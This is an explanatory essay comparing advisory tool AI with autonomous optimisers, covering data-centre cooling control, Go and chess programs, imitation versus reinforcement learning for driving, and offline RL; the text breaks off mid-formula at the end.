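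Branwen suspects that Google Maps already has a different goal of this sort. He assumes that Google tests versions of the product on users and keeps those that increase usage and advertising revenue, which would make the service as a whole a "secret agent". Even if he is right, the route search could still be an ordinary tool inside a product that Google optimises for its own purposes.

### Google's data centres

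Cooling is harder for a pure forecaster than weather, because the operators' settings change the outcome. A data centre's cooling plant has pumps, chillers (large refrigeration machines) and cooling towers that release heat outdoors. Operators choose *setpoints*, such as a target water temperature, and simpler controllers adjust the equipment to reach them.

In *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, Evans and Gao (2016) describe a system that recommended setpoints. They trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computers. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overheads add 20% to the computers' energy use. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would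 not take the plant outside its limits. Operators then reviewed the recommendations and carried them out.

This system fits Karnofsky's description of a tool almost exactly. In a test at a working data centre, Evans and Gao found that it cut cooling energy by 40% and total overhead by 15%. On a typical day they present, PUE fell when they switched the recommendations on and rose again when they switched them off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes later criticism that other researchers could not reproduce the 40% figure from what Google had published.

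Two years later, Google let the system control the cooling directly. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the idea came from the operators. They had learned useful practices from the system's recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines, but found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

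In the new arrangement, neural networks received a snapshot of the plant every five minutes and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system chose whichever combination within its safety limits had the lowest predicted energy use and sent it to the data centre, where a local control system checked it against a second set of limits before applying it. Google also had the system reject actions if its predictions about them were uncertain. If the system broke a limit, control passed automatically to the ordinary rules, and operators could take over at any time.

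Gamble and Gao report that the plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling at launch than they had historically, and around 30% less nine months later. They attribute the improvement to the growth in training data over that period, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million.

These figures are weak evidence that removing the person produced the energy savings. The advisory system's 40% and the direct system's 30% come from different measures and baselines, so they don't show that advice worked better either. But the rise from 12% to 30% happened entirely under direct control, so a change in who acted can't explain it by itself. Direct control did clearly remove the operators' work, which they had complained about. To isolate the effect of removing the person, the same model would have to run under the same limits, sometimes acting directly and sometimes through an operator.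 Neither post reports that comparison.

Google also restricted the direct system to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. Branwen assumes in his proof that an agent has all of a tool's options and more, but Google's direct system had fewer options than the system that only gave advice.

### What a controller learns by acting

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) shows in more detail how such a controller works. In this later project with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems, the researchers adapted the data centre algorithm to two sites. One was a chiller plant that served several university buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

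Every five minutes the system read 50 measurements and generated up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. For each one, ten neural networks predicted energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within limits, such as water temperatures. The system discarded combinations likely to break a limit. It then usually picked the one with the lowest

μ + σ

where μ is the average of the ten energy predictions and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose one combination has a predicted use of 100 units with σ = 2, and another 98 units with σ = 6. Their scores are 102 and 104, so the system picks the first, on which the networks agree more. In 5% of decisions it explored, favouring combinations with a low μ − σ. The scores are then 98 and 92, so it would probably try the second and learn from the result.

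For three months at each site, the learned system and Trane's rule-based controller controlled the cooling on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, leaving out the first two hours after each switch. The learned system used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial complex. Engineers had tuned the rules before the trial, so the saving over a typical plant would probably be larger. The learned system saved energy partly by running the cooling towers harder to make colder water, which used more energy in the towers but saved more in the chillers.

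The team had difficulty training the system on almost a year of records from the rule-based controller, because that controller had kept many settings the same throughout. Networks trained on the records predicted energy use well but made almost no use of the settings. This is an example of the rain dance problem, because the weather and the building's load were enough to predict what would happen under the usual rules, but a controller has to predict what would happen if it changed them.

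Luo and colleagues therefore tested the networks on questions with known answers, such as how energy use should change when a plant with a light load switches from two chillers to one. They removed inputs that let the networks make predictions without using the settings, and accepted worse predictions on average to get better answers to these questions. The networks still didn't learn some relationships until the team discarded the rule-based controller's records and trained only on data from days when the learned system was in control, although there was only about a tenth as much of it.

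So a controller needs data from varied actions, which passive records may not contain. Operators could have supplied this data by trying different settings when instructed, but a new decision every five minutes means 288 a day, and Google's operators had already found a less demanding system too much work. Direct control can therefore improve the model as well as save labour, by making experiments easier to run.

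Direct control also required a lot of human work of a different kind. Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every limit in advance. With Trane's help, the team wrote 59 limits on the settings and 24 on their results. These limits sometimes conflicted and left no permissible action, in which case the old rules took over. The learned system could take control only after a Trane operator flipped a switch, and either side could turn it off.

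### Comparison with conventional model-based control

A controller can pursue an objective for a cooling plant without reinforcement learning. *Model predictive control* (MPC) uses a model of the building and weather forecasts to plan a series of settings, such as the next 12 hours of heating. It applies the first setting, takes new measurements and plans again. Engineers have used it for decades. Luo and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning because MPC, as they describe it, needs somebody to develop and maintain a detailed physical model of each building.

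That contrast is less sharp when the model is learned from data. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018), another Google team, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, describe a system that learned a model of a server floor from a few hours of careful exploration and then used it to plan. The system regulated temperature and airflow safely and more efficiently than the existing controllers. They describe it as both model-predictive control and reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane trials as reinforcement learning but leaves out Google's data centres, because public sources don't show that the controller was anything more than predictive control.

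Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested one version of each method for a month in the same occupied house in Indiana. Compared with a constant thermostat setting, model predictive control (MPC) reduced the heat pump's energy use by 18.1% (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 30.9%) and reinforcement learning reduced it by 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3%). The two intervals overlap almost completely. Reinforcement learning also kept the house cooler, which may account for some of its saving, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Its main advantage was less engineering time. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up another house would take about six days with reinforcement learning and nine with MPC.

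They also cite a comparison in a commercial test building, where a form of MPC saved over 50% and reinforcement learning saved 48%. The savings in cooling and heating therefore seem to depend on the system predicting the effects of its settings and choosing between them. Whether it learned to do this through reinforcement learning affects the cost of installation more than the energy bill.

Results since the Trane trials are encouraging but scattered. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study in which reinforcement learning from recorded data saved 14 to 21% of energy in a working data centre. In Canada, the telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute, a research organisation, have launched a system that learns a model of each building and controls its cooling, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*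 (2024). But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real deployments has not kept up with increasingly sophisticated algorithms. It also finds that researchers working on forecasting in data centres report how accurate a model is but rarely how much energy it saved.

Some reported savings are also too high. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) point out in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* that when a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the rooms next door, which then need more heating. In their simulated example, the controlled part of a building appears to save 18% of its heating cost, but two thirds of that saving reappears as extra cost in the rest of the building, so the whole building saves only about 1.5%. Of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings, 46 described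 tests that controlled only part of a building, and none of those papers explicitly corrected for this effect. Luo and colleagues controlled and metered whole chiller plants, so their results don't have this flaw.

### Proposals to build tools instead

Several people have revived the idea of tool AI as an alternative to autonomous general systems. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the non-profit Future of Life Institute argues that society should not build AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. He considers systems with only one of these properties the least worrying, and thinks those with two need careful management.

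Aguirre's definition of a tool is broader than Karnofsky's. He counts an auction bidding program as a tool because it is narrow, even though it acts without asking anyone. Google's direct cooling system would probably qualify too, although Karnofsky would call it an agent. Aguirre accepts some autonomy as long as people make the important decisions and the system's scope has guaranteed limits. He defines a guarantee as a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, ideally a mathematical proof. The limits on the cooling systems are a modest step towards such guarantees, but Luo and colleagues could guarantee only the limits on the settings themselves, because limits on the results held only if the predictions were right.

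Aguirre thinks tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. Biologists and doctors with powerful tools would still make rapid progress, although he concedes that some cures would arrive later and considers this a real drawback. He thinks the delay is worth accepting because society can still build more autonomous systems later, but may not be able to undo the result of rushing. Tools would also bring dangers, including personalised manipulation and help for people who want to make weapons.

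The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, has published a scenario by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers in which developers concentrate on powerful systems with limited agency. Petrini and Erkers interviewed researchers, including some at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and present the scenario as plausible, not as a recommendation. They also set up public forecasting questions about its milestones so that people can judge whether it is coming about.

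Competition is the main obstacle to limiting these systems to advice. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. Google's cooling system suggests that this pressure can exist even without a competitor. The advisory version already saved energy, but its users asked for one that needed less of their time.

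However, this pressure doesn't always lead to direct control. Khabbazi and Kircher report that few buildings use advanced control, partly because decision-makers doubt that the savings seen in simulations will last in practice. Demand for autonomy therefore depends on trust in the results as well as on the cost of staff time. As general-purpose systems become more reliable, doubt will limit their use less, and a company that keeps people in charge of every decision will be slower and spend more on wages than competitors that don't. For this reason, Aguirre's proposal relies on restrictions that would bind all developers, including caps on computing power, rather than on companies choosing to build tools.

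## Go and chess: copying moves compared with playing to win

Board games offer a cleaner comparison than cooling plants do, because developers can train the same network either to predict the move a person made or to win. The rules are exact, so a program can simulate any line of play, and losing practice games does no damage. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses one network design for both purposes. A version trained on games between people predicts human moves more accurately than earlier models. The chess program Leela Chess Zero became over 100 rating points stronger with a version trained on games it had played against itself, which also helped it win tournaments against Stockfish, usually the strongest program.

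### How AlphaGo worked

A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's AlphaGo combined learning from human games with the objective of winning.

DeepMind first trained a network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games by strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan. It predicted the move correctly in 57.0% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. But the network played worse than the people it copied. Its Elo rating was 1,517, between those of two older programs, Pachi (1,298, ranked 2 dan) and Zen (1,888, ranked 6 dan). A lead of 230 Elo points means winning about 79% of games.

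DeepMind then trained a copy of the predictor by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and training made the moves from won games more likely. The predictor had taken three weeks to train. After one more day of self-play, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the predictor.

A third network, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position. It learned from 30 million positions, each from a different game the program played against itself. This was ordinary prediction, but of the results of those games rather than of human games.

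During a game, AlphaGo combined these parts in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeats four steps many times:

1. From the current position, follow the moves with the highest Q + u. Q is a move's average result so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability from the human-move predictor and N is the number of earlier visits.
2. On reaching a new position, use the predictor to assign a probability to each legal move there.
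3. Evaluate the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end by a much simpler predictor.
4. Update Q and N for every move along the path.

AlphaGo then played the move that the search had visited most. As an example of how the search chooses which move to try, suppose the bonus is exactly P/(1 + N), and the predictor gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.2. A has an average result of 0.50 after 11 visits, and B has a result of 0.48 after one. Their scores are 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55 and 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58, so the search tries B next.

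Silver and colleagues measured how strong AlphaGo was with different parts removed:

| Version | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| Human-move predictor alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search without the predictor network | 2,077 |
| Search without quick games | 2,177 |
| Search without the value network | 2,416 |
| Search with all parts, one machine | 2,890 |
| Search with all parts, many machines | 3,140 |

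Search therefore added almost 1,400 points to the predictor on one machine. Inside the search, the predictor worked better than the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. For judging positions, however, a value network based on self-play did better than one based on the human-move predictor. AlphaGo used human examples to decide which moves to consider and its own games to decide which were good. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none.

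### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain, it had a single network that started with random weights and produced both move probabilities p and an estimate v of the result. For each move in a self-play game, a tree search of 1,600 simulations used the network to produce new probabilities π, which usually favoured much stronger moves. Training then minimised

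(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights, where z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first term trains the network to predict the winner and the second trains it to predict the search's choice of move. Both are prediction errors, much like those used to copy people. The difference is that the moves to copy came from a search for wins. A better network made the search better, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

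To compare this with copying people, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught program beat the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to learn. It also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a squared error of 0.177 against 0.207 (these figures are from the paper's table; a sentence in its text gives the opposite result). After three days, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

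Small gains in how accurately AlphaGo's original predictor predicted human moves had produced large gains in playing strength. Copying good players more closely presumably helps a weak program, but the program can't learn from copying where those players are wrong. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, then came to prefer previously unknown variations.

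A larger version, trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The network alone was almost as strong as the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which had searched using 176 graphics processors. Training had replaced much of the older program's search, although search still added over 2,000 points.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could replace search and let a pure predictor play chess very well. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, searching for 50 milliseconds each time. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take about 24 years to compute one at a time. They then trained a network to predict the estimates. To play, the program predicts the chance of winning after each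 legal move and picks the move with the highest, without examining any continuations.

The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Memorisation can't explain this, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. But against other programs its rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that supplied the estimates. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people may resign lost positions that programs would play out, that programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely, or that the two sets of ratings may not be comparable.

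The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's estimates gave a value of 100% to both a forced mate in three moves and a forced mate in five. Because the program had no memory of its earlier moves, it could switch between winning plans without completing any of them. A reward discounted for delay, as with γ in reinforcement learning, would favour the faster mate. Ruoss and colleagues instead let Stockfish choose the move whenever the five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, so the program had some help from search.

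Most of the optimisation took place before training, when Stockfish searched for good moves to produce the estimates that the network learned to predict. At run time, the only optimisation left was to compare the legal moves and choose the one with the highest estimate. This step may not matter much. A version trained to copy Stockfish's chosen move did considerably worse, but mainly because it had one example per position instead of about 30.

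A finished system can therefore play chess well without searching if something else has already searched for good moves. Ruoss and colleagues note that the method needs a strong source of evaluations and is unlikely to do much better than that source. Leela's networks can also play well without search, but their skill comes from self-play training that uses search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities. Programs that search are still stronger. In April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a standard computer chess list, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

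### Playing better than the people in the data

Stockfish is a very strong player to learn from, but a predictor trained on weak players' games can sometimes surpass those players. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained separate networks to continue the written record of a game, using only games by Lichess players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received no board positions or rules. The networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500.

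This happened only at a low *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as the people in its data would. Near 0, it always plays the move it considers most probable. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 10% make each of six different mistakes. A perfect predictor of these players would play the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. Near 0 it would play the best move every time, as if the players had voted, because no single mistake is as common as the best move.

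Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, copying without lowering the temperature can't beat the best person in the data, because the copy's average score is the average of everyone's scores. In their experiments, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, mostly through large improvements in a few positions. This makes sense if weak players often play reasonably until they blunder.

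The vote fails when many players make the same mistake. If 50% choose the same bad move and 40% find the best one, the low-temperature model plays the bad move every time. This may be why the network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that random errors don't fully explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. They say their results show only that errors average out, not that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

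*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two ways for a model to surpass its sources. It can combine the knowledge of specialists, if they mostly produce examples within their specialities, or it can learn to put pieces of knowledge together in ways that no single source did. The framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences seem to be such a discovery, and they came from playing to win.

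### Predicting what a person will play

Sometimes predicting human moves is the whole task. A beginner may want an opponent who makes a beginner's mistakes, and a teacher may want to know which positions a student will find difficult. Developers usually make weaker opponents by limiting how far a strong program can search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) found that limiting the search doesn't make the program play like a weak person. Versions of Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and Leela matched at most 46%. The strongest versions of Stockfish were the best predictors even of quite weak players.

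Their own system, Maia, used a network based on AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero to several games, but trained it on human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from a narrow range of player ratings. The best version matched over 52% of moves, and each version was most accurate for players close to its own range. Adding a tree search, which makes a program stronger, lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points because it also makes the program choose moves that the person would have missed.

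Maia's most probable moves may be better than the moves of the people it copies, as in the *Transcendence* experiments. *ChessArena* (2025) gives a rating of about 1600 for the version of Maia trained on players rated around 1100.

The latest version, Maia-3, matches 57.1% of players' moves. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (November 2026) reports a model that also considers the players' clocks and beats Maia-3 by 1.3 percentage points overall, and by 4.9 when the player is almost out of time. Accuracy is unlikely to get close to 100%, because different people choose different moves in the same position. Other researchers have adapted Maia to individual players. *Matilda* (2026) cites gains of four to five points from this adaptation, although the original method needed at least 5,000 games by each player.

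General-purpose language models have also learned chess from written games. In a comparison by Monroe and colleagues, GPT-3.5 predicted 53.7% of human moves and the specialised Maia-2 predicted 52.0%, though GPT-3.5 was given the game's earlier moves and Maia-2 wasn't. A version of GPT-3.5 reached a rating of 1755 playing against other programs in tests by Ruoss and colleagues. OpenAI trained o3 to reason in words before answering, and it won an exhibition tournament for language models in 2025. But no known language model had reached competition level by such reasoning as of April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, which was written before the models released later that year.

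### Why a predictor can avoid a winning line

To get good play from a predictor, someone might ask it for the next move in a game that White goes on to win. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can produce bad play even if every prediction is correct. Suppose a queen sacrifice wins only if White follows it with several exact moves, and most players in the data who tried it made a mistake and lost. If White won, then, White probably played a safer move.

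For a move a in position s, the predictor's answer is

p(a | s, win) = π(a | s) × p(win | s, a) / p(win | s)

where π(a | s) is how often people in the data play the move. The problem is in p(win | s, a), the chance of winning after that move, because it assumes that the player will continue as those people did. The predictor doesn't take into account that its own later moves would also be chosen to fit a win.

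Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to choose three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player chooses next, and any other sequence loses.

Suppose the data come from players who choose at random. Half of them start with a diamond, and a quarter of those choose two more, so 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of all games are wins that started with a diamond. Wins that started with a heart make up 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of all games. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so a predictor asked for a winning game starts with a heart two thirds of the time. If it does start with a diamond, it then plays perfectly, because every winner who started that way chose two more diamonds. But its first choice reflects the random players' chances of choosing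 those two diamonds.

Retraining the predictor on its own winning games corrects this. When it plays, it starts with a diamond a third of the time and always wins from there, so diamond wins make up 1/3 of all games. Heart wins also make up 1/3 (2/3 × 1/2). A predictor trained on these wins therefore starts with a diamond half the time. Further rounds raise this to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, while the share of games won rises from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6, 9/10 and higher. Each round replaces the old players' later moves with the predictor's own, so it estimates more accurately what a first move leads to. Douglas and colleagues prove that, for finite games with win-or-lose rewards, repeating this exactly leads to an optimal policy, provided the original players sometimes try every move.

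They also tested the idea on tic-tac-toe, with a network trained on all 255,168 possible games. When asked to win against a random opponent, it scored 0.71 on average when it went first, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of training on its own games, it scored 0.83, still far from perfect play.

A larger network or more games of the same kind would not fix the problem, because the original predictions are already correct. Asking the predictor for a stronger player's moves can help if the data include such players and the predictor can distinguish their games from others. Search can also help, because it checks what happens after the sacrifice when the program itself chooses the next moves.

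Douglas and colleagues describe a related failure that makes a predictor too confident instead of too cautious. Suppose a trader buys a stock only when private information shows that it will rise. A model trained on the trades but not the information learns that buying leads to profit. When it imitates the trader, it may buy at random and still predict a profit, because it treats its own purchase as evidence of information that nobody had. Chess has no hidden pieces, but the record of a game leaves out the player's calculations, so a model could copy a sacrifice and treat it as evidence of a follow-up that it has not found.

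Training the model on the results of its own actions also corrects this error, because the model then sees purchases that lose money. But selecting training games by who won introduces an objective, even if each round of training is still only prediction. This makes the predictor better at achieving goals, which its developers may not want. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could preserve both flaws to limit what a powerful model can do.

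## Driving: imitating drivers compared with training on outcomes

Imitation was among the earliest ways of training a car to drive, because recordings of competent driving are plentiful. But a car that copies human drivers can make a small mistake and end up in a situation that none of those drivers had been in, whereas a program that copies human chess moves still faces an ordinary chess position after a blunder. Trial and error is also more dangerous than in chess, because a car learning that way on real roads would kill people.

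### Learning from recorded drivers

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a driving policy that Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis, trained on 30 million examples of expert driving, equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving. In each example, the network received a simplified overhead view showing the lanes, traffic lights, other road users, the car's recent positions and a planned route. It learned to predict the driver's next positions, and a separate controller turned these into steering and braking.

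The task was easier than driving from camera images because another system had already identified the objects, but copying drivers still wasn't enough. On narrow streets, the policy would get stuck behind a parked car or hit it, even when there was room to edge past.

One cause is that a network can predict a driver's actions without learning the reasons for them. A driver who is about to stop at a stop sign is already slowing down, so the network can predict the stop from the car's recent motion and ignore the sign. When the network drives, nothing makes it start slowing down, so it never stops. Bansal and colleagues hid the past motion in half of the training examples to prevent this. The Trane cooling networks that barely used the settings had a similar fault.

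Another cause is that errors accumulate. If the car drifts a little towards the kerb, the network has few examples of how to get back, because the recorded drivers were rarely so close to it. Its next prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong. ECMWF's weather model also runs on its own output, but its developers can compare a drifting forecast with the weather that followed. A recording of a driver in the middle of the lane doesn't show what that driver would have done near the kerb.

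### How errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in a fraction e of the situations the expert driver meets, and then drives for T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1.

Until its first mistake, the policy meets the same situations as the expert, so its chance of a mistake is e per step on average. The chance of at least one mistake during the trip is therefore at most eT. After a mistake, the policy may be in unfamiliar situations, where e is no guide to its accuracy. In the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs at most T. The expected extra cost, compared with the expert, is then at most

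eT × T = eT²

A hypothetical car makes ten decisions a second for 100 seconds, so T is 1,000, and e is one in 10,000. The chance of at least one mistake during the trip is at most 10%, and the extra penalty is at most 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. For a trip twice as long, the limit is 400. The first mistake would come about halfway through on average, so the true worst case is about half the limit, but it still grows with the square of T.

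Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The policy drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the developers add these examples to the data and retrain. They repeat this many times. The error rate e now describes the situations that the policy itself reaches, so it applies after a mistake as well as before. If one mistake adds at most u to the cost of the rest of the trip, the total extra cost is at most

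e × T × u

With u = 5, the limit in the example falls from 100 to 0.5, and doubling the length of the trip only doubles the limit. The reduction depends on the car being able to recover from an error. If the car has gone over a cliff, u is close to T and the limit is again about eT².

DAgger uses no reward and trains the policy only to predict what an expert would do, so accumulating error isn't in itself a reason to give a car an objective. But someone has to supply the right action for every unusual situation the policy gets into, which is easier in the racing game that Ross and colleagues used than on a public road.

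### When the length of the trip stops mattering

Many researchers concluded from these results that copying recordings must work badly for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the length of the task need not matter under four conditions:

- Training maximises the log of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's actions, as language models do, instead of counting mismatches.
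- The expert's way of driving is among those that the policy can represent.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, so that it doesn't have to learn each step separately.
- The total reward for a trip has a fixed maximum R, however many steps the trip takes.

If the expert also always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

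8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of recorded trips, |Π| is the number of policies that training chooses between, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. T does not appear. Ross and Bagnell add up the chance of a mistake over all the steps, which gives eT. Foster and colleagues instead limit the chance that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in a whole trip, and this falls as the number of recorded trips grows. A longer trip has more chances to go wrong, but its recording also contains more of the expert's decisions.

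Suppose a trip earns 1 if the car arrives safely and 0 otherwise. With a million candidate policies and δ = 5%, about 14,000 recorded trips guarantee that the learned policy fails at most one percentage point more often than the expert, whether a trip takes 100 steps or 10,000. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T². If the expert also sometimes varies its actions at random, the number of recordings needed can grow with T², and DAgger doesn't avoid this in general.

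Real driving fits these conditions only partly. Drivers differ from each other and react to things missing from the network's input, such as a pedestrian's glance. Foster and colleagues expect that copying is sometimes unstable in practice, and that interactive methods help, for reasons their assumptions don't capture. They ran their tests on a simulated walking robot, an Atari game and text generation.

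Rare dangers would also be a problem even if the theory applied perfectly. To guarantee at most one extra failure in a million trips, the example would need about 140 million recordings, and a neural network would need more because it can represent far more than a million policies. Long trips may therefore not be a fundamental obstacle to imitation, but driving demands a very low failure rate, and recordings of good drivers contain few emergencies.

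### Synthetic mistakes

Bansal and colleagues created synthetic examples of the emergencies missing from the recorded driving. They took a recorded path, moved the car at its midpoint by up to half a metre and turned it by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth path back to the original end point. The network learned from these examples how to return to its lane, and no one had to drive badly to produce them.

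Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and copying them would have taught the network to do the same. The researchers added penalties, including one for any overlap between the car's predicted position and other road users. The overlap penalty is an objective, but it scores the predicted path against recorded traffic, so it doesn't account for how other drivers would respond.

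With these changes, the policy drove a real car through turns, stop signs and traffic lights without reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues thought situations with a lot of interaction, such as merging, might still require it.

### Adding a reward for safety

Four years later, another Waymo team tried reinforcement learning. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second segments. Their policy drove in a simulator where the other road users repeated their recorded movements. Training maximised

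expected total reward + λ × log-probability of the recorded driver's actions

where λ sets the weight on imitation. The reward is zero as long as the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and becomes more negative as it gets closer. Passing half a metre from a parked car, for example, earns −0.5. The reward doesn't mention traffic laws, comfort or progress, which the policy has to pick up from the recordings.

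A classifier picked out the segments most likely to lead to a collision or near miss, and the policies did best when trained on the hardest tenth of segments. The table shows how often each policy then hit something or left the road, and how far it travelled compared with the recorded driver.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Distance travelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
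| Copying recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In closed-loop imitation, the policy drives in the simulator and learns to reach situations like those people reach. It has no reward for safety. Lu and colleagues report that the combined method had 38% fewer failures than closed-loop imitation on the hardest segments. The combined method had 55% fewer failures than plain copying, and about half of that reduction came from closed-loop training without any safety reward.

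The safety reward therefore helped in dangerous situations. Over all segments, the combined policy did slightly worse than closed-loop imitation, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. The combined policy also covered less distance, which gives a car fewer chances to hit something. Shorter distance alone can't explain the benefit in dangerous situations, because the policy trained only by reinforcement learning covered the least distance and still failed more often. Adding a small reward for progress made the combined policy travel further with little loss of safety.

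The simulator probably made the combined policy look worse than it was. Of 40 sampled failures, 15 occurred because the policy had departed from the recording and a replayed vehicle, which couldn't react, ran into it. For closed-loop imitation, six of 40 failures had this cause.

### Learning from rewards in recorded data

A developer without a good simulator can still use rewards. *Offline reinforcement learning* uses recordings that include each action's reward and the situation that followed. It estimates how much reward each action leads to in the long run, then chooses the actions with the highest estimates. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) examines when this works better than copying the same recordings.

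If the recordings come from a perfect expert and nothing more is known about the task, it isn't. Both methods fail in situations that the data don't cover, and rewards for the expert's actions say nothing about them. Kumar and colleagues identify circumstances that favour rewards:

- The reward is sparse, as when a robot succeeds or fails once per attempt, and only a few situations require the expert's exact action.
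- The data are noisy and the task is long. Rewards then distinguish good actions from bad ones, whereas copying reproduces both.

Imitation training treats every action as equally important, even in critical situations. On an empty road, a driver can hold the wheel in many slightly different ways without consequence, while at a busy junction there may be only one safe moment to go. Training with rewards can give more weight to the choices that matter.

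For noisy data, the theory uses a number C that measures how well the recordings cover what the best policy would do. C equals 1 if they come from that policy, and is higher if they don't. With the total reward limited to 1, the shortfall from copying is at most roughly

(C − 1)H/2 + SH/N

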